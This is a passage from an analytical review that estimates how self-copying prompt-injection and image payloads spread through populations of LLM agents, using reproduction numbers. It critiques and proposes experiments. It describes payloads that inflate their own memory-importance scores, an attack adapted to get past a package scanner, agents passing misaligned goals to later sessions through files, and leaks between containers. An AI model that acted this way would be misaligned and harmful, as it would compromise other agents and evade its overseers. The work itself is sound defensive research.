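Suppose a system has coding agents and reviewing agents. An infected coder infects 0.5 other coders and 1.6 reviewers on average, while an infected reviewer infects 0.4 coders and 0.5 other reviewers. For two types, *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) gives the spectral radius as:

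ρ = (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2

Here a and d, the infections within each type, are both 0.5, and b and c, the infections between types, are 0.4 and 1.6. The result is 1.3, so the two types can sustain an outbreak together, though neither could alone.

A coder infects 2.1 agents in total and a reviewer infects 0.9. After a few hops there are about two infected reviewers for each infected coder, so R0 is (2.1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or 1.3. The simple average, 1.5, is too high because it weights the two types equally. An estimate based only on the first hop from an infected coder would be 2.1, which is also too high.

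The types can also be agents and documents. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) uses a matrix of this form for contaminated data and the models trained on it, where data infects only models and models infect only data. Suppose an infected agent writes 3 infected documents and each document infects 0.75 agents on average. One agent then leads to 2.25 infected agents, but the spectral radius is √(3 × 0.75), or 1.5, because the matrix treats agent to document and document to agent as separate steps. The threshold is the same, since one number exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. But 1.5 isn't comparable with an R that measures spread from agent to agent, like those in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

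A spectral radius is a reproduction number only if the matrix counts new infections. The matrix in *Contagion Networks* measures shifts in preference, so its spectral radius would not be an R0 even if Liu removed the self-influence entries that push it above 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) instead counts secondary false contributions to a discussion and gives a new reproduction number for each round.

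Filling in the matrix that Wu and colleagues propose would require logs of handoffs and recoveries from a running group of agents, as well as adoption rates for every pair of types.

### A formula that can't return less than 1

Some studies estimate the reproduction number from the share of a population that ends up infected. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) tracked mentions of capabilities, such as programming tools or attack techniques, in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They calculated R0 as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that had mentioned a given category, out of all agents that had mentioned any capability. About 72% had mentioned a dual-use capability, which gave an R0 of 3.53. R0 was 2.33 for benign capabilities and 1.26 for risky ones.

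This formula is correct for an SIS model if the outbreak has reached its plateau and f is the share of agents infected at that time. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead used the share of agents that had ever made a reference, which can only rise. They acknowledge that any use at all produces an R0 above 1. The estimate also depends on the denominator, and dividing by all agents on the platform lowers the range to 1.09–1.39.

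They also conclude that even a 70% cut in transmission with faster recovery would leave every category above 1. This conclusion seems to be an artefact of the formula. They write that R0 falls in proportion to transmission, so a 30% cut should lower 3.53 to 2.47, but they report 2.01, which is the formula's result if f falls by 30%. An R0 calculated this way can't go below 1. With the proportional rule, a 70% cut would lower R0 to 0.70 for benign capabilities and 0.38 for risky ones.

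To test whether the references spread at all, the researchers shuffled the times of posts 1,000 times. The timing of benign and dual-use references was unlikely to be due to chance, but the timing of risky references was entirely consistent with chance (p = 0.993). The test therefore found no sign of transmission for risky references, the category with the R0 of 1.26.

### Why R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak

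An outbreak with an R0 above 1 can still die out by chance at the start, so *AgentWorm* overstates the threshold when it says that any R0 above 1 "guarantees" a self-sustaining outbreak. Wu and colleagues describe it more accurately, saying that a large cascade has a non-zero probability when R0 is above 1.

That probability depends on k as well as R. If s is the chance that an outbreak from one seed dies out, then every offspring of that seed must also start a chain that dies out. For a negative binomial distribution this means:

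s = (1 + R(1 − s)/k)^(−k)

The table gives the solutions in a population too large for infections to run short of new agents.

| R | Equally infectious agents | k = 1 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 83% | 91% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 50% |

If infectiousness varies as much as it did for Kimi-K2.6, a payload with an R of 2 will usually fail to start an outbreak from a single seed. Five single-seed tests without an outbreak are therefore only weak evidence that a payload doesn't spread, because one with an R of 2 would produce that result about one time in six.

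Niu and colleagues found similar probabilities when they simulated 32 agents without language models and defined an outbreak as at least seven agents ever infected. Only 20% of 500 runs produced an outbreak at an R of 1.20, and 58% did at an R of 2.40, close to the 17% and 58% that the formula gives for k = 1. That value of k is appropriate because agents in their model recover at a constant rate, so some stay infectious much longer than others. At an R of 0.64, about 5% of runs still produced an outbreak.

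Even within one model, R alone doesn't determine the probability of an outbreak. When Niu and colleagues gave each agent a fixed communication budget, R was 1.2 in every layout, but the chance of an outbreak ranged from 16% to 28%. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* makes the same point about human disease and adds that large outbreaks are possible even with an R0 below 1 if infectiousness varies.

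### Speed and size

R counts infections per generation, so the speed of spread also depends on how long a generation takes. If every generation interval has the same length T, the number of new infections doubles every T × ln 2/ln R. With the pooled R of 1.66 and an interval of 10 steps from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the doubling time is about 14 steps. The interval mostly reflects how often the simulation gave assistants a turn, so it can't be converted into hours.

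Real intervals vary, and the average alone can be badly misleading because early infections contribute far more to growth than late ones. With 5% recovery, a Minimax-M2.5 agent in the *AgentWorm* projection infects 84 others, at an average of 20 cycles after its own infection. The doubling formula would put the doubling time at about 3 cycles, but the number of infected agents in the projection doubles in less than half a cycle. This is because each agent infects about four others in its first cycle, and those begin spreading the infection at once.

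The number of infected agents in that projection grows about fivefold per cycle. Starting from one agent, roughly 3,000 of the 40,000 would be infected after five cycles. The paper says in one passage that nearly all the agents would be infected after about 5 cycles, and in another that this would take 7 to 8. Only the estimate of 7 to 8 cycles is plausible at that growth rate.

The size of an outbreak depends on how many new agents the payload can reach. In the six-agent experiment by Niu and colleagues, R was highest, at 1.67, when every agent was linked to every other, but the false answer never spread past the first hop because the seed agent had already exposed all the others. On average, a third of the other agents adopted the false answer, the same share as in the layout with an R of 1.33.

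When R is below 1 and there is only one type of agent, Wu and colleagues' formula gives an expected outbreak size of 1/(1 − R) infected agents per seed, including the seed itself. That is 2 agents at an R of 0.5 and 20 at an R of 0.95. An operator whose agents often start behaving unsafely on their own could therefore have a serious problem even with R below 1.

### *Critical Mass* and the share of agents to protect

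Jenkins's *Critical Mass*, a theoretical paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, defines a basic reproduction number for corrupted behaviour that spreads through networks of agents that trust one another. It derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes the whole system to fail, checks them in simulations and proposes interventions inspired by vaccination. It also predicts a sharp transition to self-sustaining collusion once the population, the density of links or the communication bandwidth passes a critical value.

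The theory may help explain which features of a network matter most. To use it on a deployed system, an operator would still need contact, adoption and recovery rates for that system's agents.

The definition of R0 also matters when deciding how many agents to vaccinate. In a well-mixed population, the standard rule is to make more than 1 − 1/R0 of the agents immune. With the per-cycle figure of 4.2 from *AgentWorm*, the rule gives 76%. Each infected agent would then still cause about one new infection per cycle for 20 cycles, so the outbreak would continue. With the lifetime figure of 84, the operator would have to protect about 99%.

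## Populations in which every agent runs the same base model

Most of the reproduction numbers above come from simulations in which every agent runs the same base model. If a payload works on one copy of a model, it should work on nearly all the others, so the simulation would overstate how far the payload spreads among a mixture of models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares such a population to a computer network that runs identical software, which a single exploit can compromise. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, argues that a monoculture removes the variation in susceptibility that would otherwise slow the spread.

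The objection is serious, but copies of one model don't all respond alike. Only 40% of the Kimi-K2.5 trials in *AgentWorm* ended in full infection, and in *Share-Borne AI Virus* a clean GPT-5.6 Luna assistant adopted the goal 69% of the time after reading an infected document. A single-model simulation can also understate spread if its model is more resistant than those that deployed agents use. The objection matters most when researchers have built the payload for the same model that every agent runs.

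### How common the design is

In the main runs of *Agent Smith*, all the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and differed only in their albums and in role-playing prompts that set a name, gender and personality. *Cowpox* (2025), which tests a defence against the same attack, also had every agent query one model, partly to reduce computation. The researchers add that this makes the system more vulnerable and so gives the defence a harder test. That added vulnerability makes a single model useful for testing a defence, but it can also exaggerate the strength of an attack.

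Most studies of text payloads also use a single model per population. Every assistant in a *Share-Borne AI Virus* workflow ran on the same model. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed the whale payload through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and the AI-supremacy payload through a team of Gemini agents. *AgentWorm* tested five models but projected each result onto a population of 40,000 agents all running that model.

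Testing several models one at a time doesn't show how a population that mixes them would behave. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its attack separately for each of four models, so each of its four infection rates is for a different payload. The rates don't show whether the payload tuned for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would infect an assistant running on Luna.

### One image built against two models

Gu and colleagues did run one mixed population of 256 agents, half running LLaVA-1.5 and half running InstructBLIP, another small model that takes images and text. By the end, nearly all the agents of both kinds were infected.

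But the researchers had built the image against both models. The run therefore shows that one image can work on two models at once when the attacker can prepare it for both. It doesn't test whether an image built for one model also works on one the attacker has never tried. To test this, the researchers would have had to build the image against LLaVA-1.5 alone and release it into the same population.

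The agents in the mixed population also used the same retrieval module to choose which image to send. It was built on CLIP, a separate model that matches text to images. The base model wrote the text for the search, CLIP picked the image, and the harness copied it into the other agent's album. The component most responsible for spreading the image was therefore the same in every agent.

### A worked example with two model families

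A small calculation shows when mixing models matters. Suppose the agents belong to two model families, A and B, and each infected agent contacts four others at random before it recovers. An infected A agent infects 80% of the A agents and 10% of the B agents it contacts. An infected B agent infects 30% of the A agents and 10% of the B agents it contacts.

If half the agents are A, an infected A agent contacts two agents from each family. It infects 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 A agents and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 B agents. An infected B agent infects 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 A agents and 0.2 B agents. These four numbers form a next-generation matrix, and its spectral radius is R0:

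R0 = (1.6 + 0.2 + √((1.6 − 0.2)² + 4 × 0.2 × 0.6)) / 2 = 1.68

| Share of agents in family A | Total infected by one A agent | Total infected by one B agent | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | – | 3.2 |
| Half | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.68 |
| One fifth | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| None | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A simulation containing only A agents would give an R0 of 3.2. This is nearly twice the true value for the half-and-half population, although it correctly predicts that an outbreak can grow there. The prediction is wrong when A agents make up a fifth of the population, because outbreaks die out when the A share is below about 27%.

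Most of this fall in R0 comes from adding resistant agents. When A is a fifth of the population, the weighted average of 3.2 and 0.4 is 0.96, so the difficulty of crossing between families accounts only for the further drop to 0.80. If an agent's chance of infection depended only on its own model, and all agents made the same number of contacts and recovered equally fast, R0 would equal the number of contacts multiplied by the average adoption rate. The R0 of a mixed population would then lie between that of its most susceptible model and that of its most resistant one.

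Diversity itself protects a population when payloads are specific to a model family. If adoption is 0.8 within every family and 0.1 between any two, R0 is 3.2 with one family, 1.8 with two equal families and 0.96 with five, even though every family is equally vulnerable to payloads from its own members. The objection to single-model simulations is therefore much stronger if payloads are far less effective between models than within them.

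### How well payloads cross between models

Evidence is limited, but some unsafe behaviour clearly does spread between agents running different base models. In the handoff experiment by Wu and colleagues, a Qwen model wrote all the unfinished malicious work, and agents running DeepSeek and GLM models often carried out the harm too. The Qwen recipient did so most often, but it was the same modified model that wrote the work, with weakened refusals, so this isn't evidence that work from the same model is more persuasive.

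The results in *AgentWorm* suggest that the benefit of mixing base models depends on how the payload reaches an agent. The study used the same fixed templates on all five models. When the payload arrived through an add-on software package, success rates were between 87% and 91% for four models and 53% for Kimi-K2.5. When an infected agent sent the instructions as text, success rates ranged from 31% for Kimi-K2.5 to 96% for Minimax-M2.5.

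If each infected agent has five contacts per cycle, as the paper assumes, it would cause 4.8 new infections per cycle by the text route in an all-Minimax population. In an equal mixture of the five models, it would cause about 2.8, if only the recipient's model affects the chance of infection. For software packages, the same change would lower the figure only from about 4.6 to 4.1. The assumption about recipients is untested, because the study reports no trials in which the infected agent and its target ran on different models.

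In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) mixed models within a group. Three agents answered each question, read each other's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In some groups, one agent had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers then replaced one of the two honest agents with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows how often a group lost a correct answer, meaning that all its honest agents were right at first but at least one was wrong at the end.

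| Original model and test | One model, no adversary | One model, with adversary | With adversary, one honest agent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The replacement helped in all three settings, but the reason is unclear. gpt-oss-120b was one of the two honest agents in each mixed group, so part of the improvement may come from its own resistance to the wrong answer, with little benefit to the other agent. Changing the group also changes which questions all the honest agents get right at first. Testing a group running only gpt-oss-120b, with the same kind of adversary, would help separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better model.

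The study also found that an adversary running a different model can mislead the honest agents. When two Llama agents were grouped with an adversary running on gpt-oss-120b, the honest agents' final accuracy was 22%, compared with 42% in an all-Llama group with no adversary. These experiments measured wrong answers to test questions. Such answers carry no instruction to copy themselves, so the results are evidence about adoption, not repeated spread.

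### Different prompts, tools and harnesses on one model

Agents that share a base model can still differ in ways that affect infection. A system prompt may give one agent a narrow task and another no task. One agent may have permission to edit its own standing instructions, while another can only read documents. Such differences could produce families like A and B even if every agent runs the same model.

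Superficial differences between agents seem to offer little protection against infection. More varied chats delayed the outbreak in *Agent Smith* by only about two rounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave agents one of five personalities, including a pirate and a Zen master, but this did not protect them from payloads containing a request for action. Giving agents coding tasks lowered infection more, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and failed to pass the payload on. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced infection, because they trusted the messages less.

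*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested how well the wording of agents' posts identifies their base model and their persona. Accuracy was 92% for the base model and 33% for the persona. The persona result was 14 times better than chance, a multiple the base model result could match only if there were at least 15 models to choose from. Personas therefore do change how agents write, but neither figure measures how easily an agent takes up a payload.

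Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Hermes Agent, a separate harness, scans add-on packages and loads their full instructions only when needed. Its scanner blocked all the original *AgentWorm* payloads. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the software-package route on OpenClaw with the same base model. In a population split between the two harnesses, the original payload would not have spread from OpenClaw agents to Hermes agents, though an attacker who prepared for both harnesses could have reached both groups.

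### How concentrated deployed agents are

The main reply to the objection is that deployed agents may be nearly as uniform as simulated ones. If a company runs all its agents on one model, a single-model simulation is the right one for them, whatever other companies use. Clustering has the same effect in a larger population, because agents mostly contact others in their own model family. In the worked example, A agents might be a fifth of the population but make four fifths of their contacts with each other. Each infected A agent would then infect 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56 other A agents, which is enough to sustain an outbreak among them.

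Public usage data for 2026 are too limited to show how concentrated the market is. *AgentWorm* took four of its five models from the top ten on OpenRouter's March 2026 leaderboard of OpenClaw use. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many developers. The four models came from different developers and together processed more than 3 trillion tokens a month. This suggests that OpenClaw agents ran on a mixture of models, but it doesn't show any model's share of total use, and the leaderboard leaves out agents that don't use OpenRouter.

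The evidence for a shared harness is better. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, according to the project's own telemetry. *AgentWorm* examined 82 readable configuration files published on GitHub. None turned on the isolated environment that stopped the attack in its tests, and only three restricted which commands an agent could run. Most of the files were templates or backups, and careful operators may be less likely to publish theirs, so these proportions may not hold for all installations.

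Models with different names may share weaknesses as well as errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that they often have similar architectures, training data and training methods. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* warns that a model trained on a larger model's outputs can inherit the larger model's exploitable defects. It adds that separate attack success rates for each model can't reveal these shared defects. Two models may each be infected by half of the payloads in a test, but one payload can infect both only if the two halves overlap.

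Even a diverse population may offer little protection if each message has many readers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* considers a forum where every agent reads every post, and finds that even the most resistant of its models passes the threshold with more than ten agents. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it uses success rates for injected instructions, and an agent that follows an instruction may not pass it on.

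### What a fair test would vary

In a fair test, researchers would develop the payload on one model and then freeze it before trying it on others. They would pair every model as sender with every model as recipient, because a sender may reword the payload and make it more or less persuasive. The adoption rates from these pairs would fill in the matrix for the mixed population, and the researchers could check the matrix's predictions by running populations with different shares of each model.

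The number of agents, contacts and seeds should stay the same throughout. Liu found that using three evaluators instead of one reduced measured contagion by 69%, although the evaluators had almost identical preferences. Liu attributes the reduction to averaging, not diversity, so a study that added models by adding agents could mistake the effect of averaging for an effect of diversity.

Experiments also need to control which agents interact. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* found that how agents engaged with one another depended strongly on their base models. If agents prefer to reply to others running the same model, a population that looks well mixed will behave like a clustered one. Researchers could assign contacts at random to measure adoption, then let agents choose their own contacts to see how much the result changes.

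Prompts and harnesses should vary separately from models, so that researchers can tell which difference slowed the payload. The number of trials is manageable if they begin with pairs of agents. Five models make 25 pairings of sender and recipient, so 50 trials per pairing would total 1,250, compared with 2,250 in *AgentWorm*. Each pairing's adoption rate would have a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.1.

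## Simulated memory and contact patterns

Testing more base models gives better estimates of adoption rates, but R0 also depends on how long an agent stays infectious and how many others it reaches in that time. In a simulation, researchers largely choose both. The type of memory mostly determines how long an infection lasts, and the schedule of chats or documents determines who can infect whom. Changing either can move R0 above or below 1, even with the same payload and model.

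### A short album of images

Agents in *Agent Smith* add an image to their album about every other round, and a full album drops its oldest image. Unless the agent receives another copy, the harmful image therefore lasts about 4 rounds in an album of two, 12 in an album of six and 20 in an album of ten. The agent asks the question in half of those rounds, so R0 would equal the album size if every question infected a clean agent.

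Gu and colleagues tested all three sizes on 256 agents with varied chats. The table shows their results for one version of the image, next to the fastest possible early growth if every question infects and carriers receive no new copies.

| Album size | Highest possible R0 | Fastest early growth per round | Currently infected at round 16 | First round at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 31% | 54% | 23.2 |
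| 6 | 6 | 49% | 88% | 17.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 78% | 18.4 |

Cutting the album from ten images to two delayed the outbreak by about five rounds, but cutting it from ten to six did not slow it. The growth column explains most of this. In an album of six, a carrier has usually infected several agents before it loses the image. With room for four more images, it infects more agents, but too late to speed up the outbreak. The extra infections would still make the outbreak harder to stop.

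The researchers attribute the slightly slower spread with ten images to the agent having more ordinary images to choose from when it sends one. They may be right, but the effect is small. With three other versions of the harmful image, results for albums of six and ten differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at round 16. The standard test also gave 81%, compared with 78% in the bottom row, even though both had the same listed settings, so differences of a few points may be noise.

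Lengthening the agents' text history from 3 to 9 or 15 entries had no consistent effect. The payload was in the album, so text memory may still matter for payloads that spread as text.

### Memories that compete for retrieval

An infection can also end without the agent losing the payload. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The software retrieved only three memories at a time for each agent. It ranked memories by relevance, by how recently the agent had last retrieved them and by importance, which a language model rated from 1 to 10.

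GPT-4o gave the basic payload an average importance rating of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. A version that also influenced this rating scored 10.00. It infected every agent after about 5 turns in the town of 10 agents and 11 turns in the town of 50. Each retrieval also reset the recency score, which made the next retrieval more likely.

The infectious period in this design depends on what else the agent remembers. The basic payload may have lasted three turns only because the agents started with few memories, so it stayed among the top three until they accumulated more. Agents with a long history might have stopped retrieving it sooner. But the payload stays in the store unless something deletes it, so a later conversation on a related subject could bring it back. A short simulation could end before that happened and count the agent as recovered.

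Lee and Tiwari also describe the spread as more efficient in larger towns, because the time to full infection grew more slowly than the population. Any outbreak that grows exponentially shows this pattern, so the result isn't evidence that larger populations are more vulnerable.

### Files that the harness reloads

*Memorix* (2026) describes how current agents keep state between sessions. The harness loads rule files, such as AGENTS.md, in full before the agent starts work, but ordinary files enter the context only if the agent opens them. A payload in the main rule file therefore reaches the model in every session, while the same text in an old report might never reach it again.

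In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that saved the payload's goal and the instruction to spread it in their memory files almost always kept both for the 15 time steps the researchers could measure. These short runs don't show how long a payload would survive if a user edited the file or the harness condensed old notes.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested longer gaps without an outside attacker. They gave an agent a misaligned goal in its system prompt but withheld something it needed to carry out the goal. The agent could leave a note for a later session, in which an agent with a neutral prompt had an unrelated task and the means to carry out the goal. Some goals persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work. The experiment measures a single hop between sessions, so it provides an infectious period but not a reproduction number.

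Without the memory tool, agents still saved the goal in 74% of sessions by writing it to an ordinary file. The later agent found the goal and acted on it in 11% of runs, compared with 71% when the tool was available. A "no memory" condition is therefore misleading if agents keep access to the same disk.

Of the memory designs, editable files are closest to what personal assistants and coding agents use in 2026. For each design, the table gives the likely direction of error when someone applies its results to such an assistant.

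| Simulated memory | What ends an infection | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Short first-in-first-out store | Newer items push the payload out | Deflates spread, because a file can hold the payload much longer |
| Store with scored retrieval | Other memories rank higher | Deflates spread if the payload ranks low; the error is small if it always ranks near the top |
| File reloaded every session, which nobody cleans | The simulation ends | Inflates spread if real users or harnesses remove old notes |

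These directions apply only to how long an infection lasts. The *Agent Smith* harness also sends an image in every chat, whereas an assistant with an infected memory file may rarely write documents or may leave the payload out of them. The short album lowers the simulated spread and the constant sending raises it, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Random pairs, chains and fixed teams

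Random pairing gives every agent a new partner in almost every round, so infected agents rarely meet other infected agents until the outbreak is large. Agents in a company probably exchange material with the same few others most of the time, so random pairing will usually overstate how fast and how widely an outbreak would spread there.

Random pairing also leaves out hubs, so it can underestimate spread. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let agents form their own network, fixed the connections and then ran five rounds of communication. Some types of agent became dominant and amplified information, and false content became more common when the dominant agents were unreliable. A payload that started with a dominant agent could reach many others in one hop.

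In a chain, one resistant agent can stop the spread, unless later agents can also read messages from the agents before it. Lee and Tiwari compared chains where all agents shared the full message history with chains where each agent saw only part of the history from earlier agents. Self-copying payloads succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the history.

The version with a shared history is weak evidence of onward transmission, because the last agent can read the first agent's infected text directly. When histories were partial, payloads without a self-copying instruction did not spread easily beyond two agents. With shared histories, they stole data more successfully than self-copying payloads in the longer chains. A count of compromised agents would therefore be a poor measure of how many times a payload passed from one agent to the next.

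The layout of a fixed team can by itself change whether errors are predicted to spread or die out. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reported an R0 of 0.86 when agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents, so a study that tested only the ring would have predicted that errors die out. Neither value applies to unsafe instructions, because this R0 counts false contributions to a discussion.

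*Corrupting Ties* used five agents on the same base model in every layout, so team size and base model cannot explain differences between layouts. However, the fully connected and mesh teams decided by majority vote, while the star, chain and cycle teams relied on one designated agent. If the final decision is less biased in a fully connected team, voting might be the reason. Comparing the agents' individual decisions after the same number of turns would be a fairer test of the layout.

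### Encounter and conversion

When agents share documents instead of chatting, contact happens only if an agent opens the right file. *Share-Borne AI Virus* splits the probability that a clean assistant becomes infected when it reads a document into encounter, the probability that the document carries the payload, and conversion, the probability that the assistant then adopts the payload's goal. Across the four base models, encounter ranged from 0.18 to 0.55, and conversion from 0.69 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 1.00 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

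The infection probability per read is the encounter rate multiplied by the conversion rate, which gives 12% for an encounter rate of 0.18 and a conversion rate of 0.69. Raising conversion to 1.00 would increase it only to 18%, while raising the encounter rate to 0.55 would increase it to 38%. The researchers conclude that exposure limits spread more than resistance does.

This is true of the simulations, but encounter depends on the base model as well as the network. Assistants running on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the goal in 83% to 86% of the documents they wrote while infected, and the other two models did so about half as often. A base model that leaves the payload out of its documents protects other agents even if it readily adopts the goal itself. Conversion misses this effect because it only measures whether an agent adopts the goal after reading it.

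The encounter rates may also be higher than they would be in a real office. The researchers calculated them only from reads of documents that their judge had examined. Including the unexamined files would lower the rates if most of them were clean. The workflows were short and built around handoffs, while a real assistant might open hundreds of unrelated files for every document that a colleague's assistant wrote.

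### Documents that outlast the infection

An infected document can spread the payload after its author has recovered. In one of the study's 30-assistant runs, one document directly infected 14 readers over 41 steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, counting those that its readers went on to cause. This document was an extreme case, as the median delay between when an infected document was written and when it infected a reader was 3 steps.

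An infected document stays in circulation after a reader resists it. In one run, the first assistant to read one of the three original infected documents never adopted the goal. A test that checked only whether that assistant adopted the goal would have counted the attack as a failure. But three other assistants later read the same document and became infected. They and the agents infected through them made up 25 of the 28 infections in that run.

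For shared documents, the infectious period should therefore run until the last infectious read, whether or not the author is still infected. Suppose an operator resets an infected assistant one step after it writes a document, and four other assistants read that document over the next month. A model that multiplies contacts per step by the duration of the memory infection, here one step, would miss nearly all of this spread, because the document could infect readers for a month.

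The simulations could overestimate or underestimate how far unsafe behaviour spreads. Real documents go out of date, and people archive them or replace them with clean versions, so a document that still has readers throughout the run may be unusual. But the runs lasted at most 55 steps, and a widely used template could circulate for much longer.

### Networks built to carry an outbreak

The choice of networks also affects what the results can support. Before any agent ran, a program decided which documents each assistant would read and write in the three large workflows in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. It placed 65% to 80% of the assistants within three hops of a seed and gave every assistant between two and six independent documents through which the payload could arrive. The stated aim was for outbreaks to "neither die out nor saturate trivially".

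The builders selected networks that could carry a large outbreak, and the payload infected at least 60% of assistants in all 12 runs. Selecting networks this way is sensible for studying how outbreaks develop, since runs that end at once provide little data, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how likely an outbreak is.

The error could be large. Suppose one workplace in five has a network like these, and a seed causes an outbreak in 90% of such workplaces but only 10% of the others. The overall probability of an outbreak is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, but a researcher who simulated only the well-connected workplaces would report 90%.

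The rule inflates the chance of an outbreak and probably early R, because R depends on how many readers the program assigned to each document. But it could reduce the size or speed of the worst outbreaks, because it excludes networks in which one document reaches everyone immediately. Comparisons between base models are more reliable, because all four were tested on the same networks, schedules and seed positions.

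The study's smaller workflows had a similar filter. The builders rejected any workflow in which some person would never be exposed, and in those they kept, the seed could reach every assistant through reads and writes in the right order. Among these workflows, measures such as group size, network density and the number of readers per document hardly predicted the share infected, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07 when the researchers pooled the four models. The sample left out the workflows most likely to stop a payload, in which some people never receive anything from the seed, so the weak correlations don't show that network structure is unimportant.

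### Contacts that simulations leave out

A simulation can also miss contacts that exist in a real deployment. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, operate browsers or use business software. Operators of these systems run many tests in parallel and expect them to be separate. The researchers read the default settings and published launch instructions, then tested some of the possible paths on their own machines.

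The default setup of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, put two supposedly separate containers (isolated software environments) on the same network, which let the researchers pass random markers from one to the other without a shared folder. Disabling the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. Harbor, another system for running such tests, created a separate network for each session, and a similar transfer failed.

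Information could also pass between attempts through storage and shared applications. The scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, gave separate attempts different result files but the same workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. Some browser tests shared accounts on the same web application, where an agent might leave text for a later one. The researchers identified this second path from the code and did not test whether information passed through it. Two other systems had effective barriers. One disabled networking, and the other created fresh data for each trial.

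The 14 cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such paths are. The researchers also supplied the other container's network address, which an agent would otherwise have had to find. However, when agents in the experiments by Das and colleagues lost their memory tool, they used ordinary files instead without being told to, so it is risky to assume that agents will use only the channels a designer intended.

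Leaving out a real path makes the estimated spread too low. An experiment can also underestimate spread if an unintended path, such as shared files, connects agents that are supposed to be isolated. Some of those agents' failures may then come from transmission, so subtracting their failure rate from the connected group's would remove part of the effect. Researchers can check for such paths by placing a random marker in each isolated run and searching for it in the others, including runs that start later on the same machine.

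### Varying memory and contacts together

Experiments should vary memory and contacts together, because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose each contact has a 70% chance of infecting a clean agent. The table shows R0 when an infection lasts 4 or 100 time steps and an infected agent makes a contact every step or every ten steps.

| | One contact every step | One contact every 10 steps |
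|---|---|---|
| Infection lasts 4 steps | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Infection lasts 100 steps | 70 | 7 |

When contacts are less frequent, the short memory prevents a sustained outbreak but the long one does not. A researcher who tested only a contact every step, where R0 is above 1 for both memories, might conclude that memory doesn't affect whether an outbreak can occur. Similarly, a researcher who tested only the long memory would find that less frequent contact never brings R0 below 1.

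A practical experiment could cross three kinds of memory (a short store, scored retrieval and a reloaded file) with three contact patterns (random pairs, clusters with occasional links between them, and a network with a few widely read agents). All nine conditions should use the same payload, base model, number of agents and number of seeds. They should also have the same total number of messages or document reads. Otherwise, unsafe behaviour might spread further in a better-connected network simply because its agents communicate more. For the reloaded file, the researchers should also vary how often someone cleans it, rather than assume that nobody does.

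Each condition needs several randomly generated networks, and researchers should keep those in which the payload can't travel far. They should report the share of agents that each seed could have reached, so readers can tell whether an outbreak failed because there was no path or because agents resisted. Wu and colleagues also recommend varying where the seeds start. Comparing outbreaks that start at a random agent with those that start at the agent read by the most others would show how much the result depends on the starting point.

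Another useful test is to shuffle which documents go to which agents, while keeping the number that each agent reads and writes the same. If the infection ratio stays the same, the volume of sharing probably explains it. If the ratio changes substantially, the result depends on the particular network, and the researchers should not present it as a property of the payload.

Giving R and the share of runs with an outbreak for each of the nine conditions is more informative than averaging them, which would hide what the experiment was meant to show. For example, one base model might be more susceptible than another in all nine conditions, while R is above 1 in only four. The ranking of the models would then be reasonably robust to the simulation's design, but any claim that the payload can sustain an outbreak would need to specify the memory and contact pattern.

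## Missing safeguards and payloads tuned before the test

A simulation with realistic memory and contacts can still overstate the risk. Its agents may lack protections that deployed agents have, such as filters, restricted permissions and people who check the work. The researchers may also have tuned the payload against the model they then test, in which case the adoption rate is for the best payload they could find rather than a typical one. Both choices tend to raise R. Tests of defences often understate the risk, because they use payloads that nobody has adapted to the defence.

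### Protections that test populations lack

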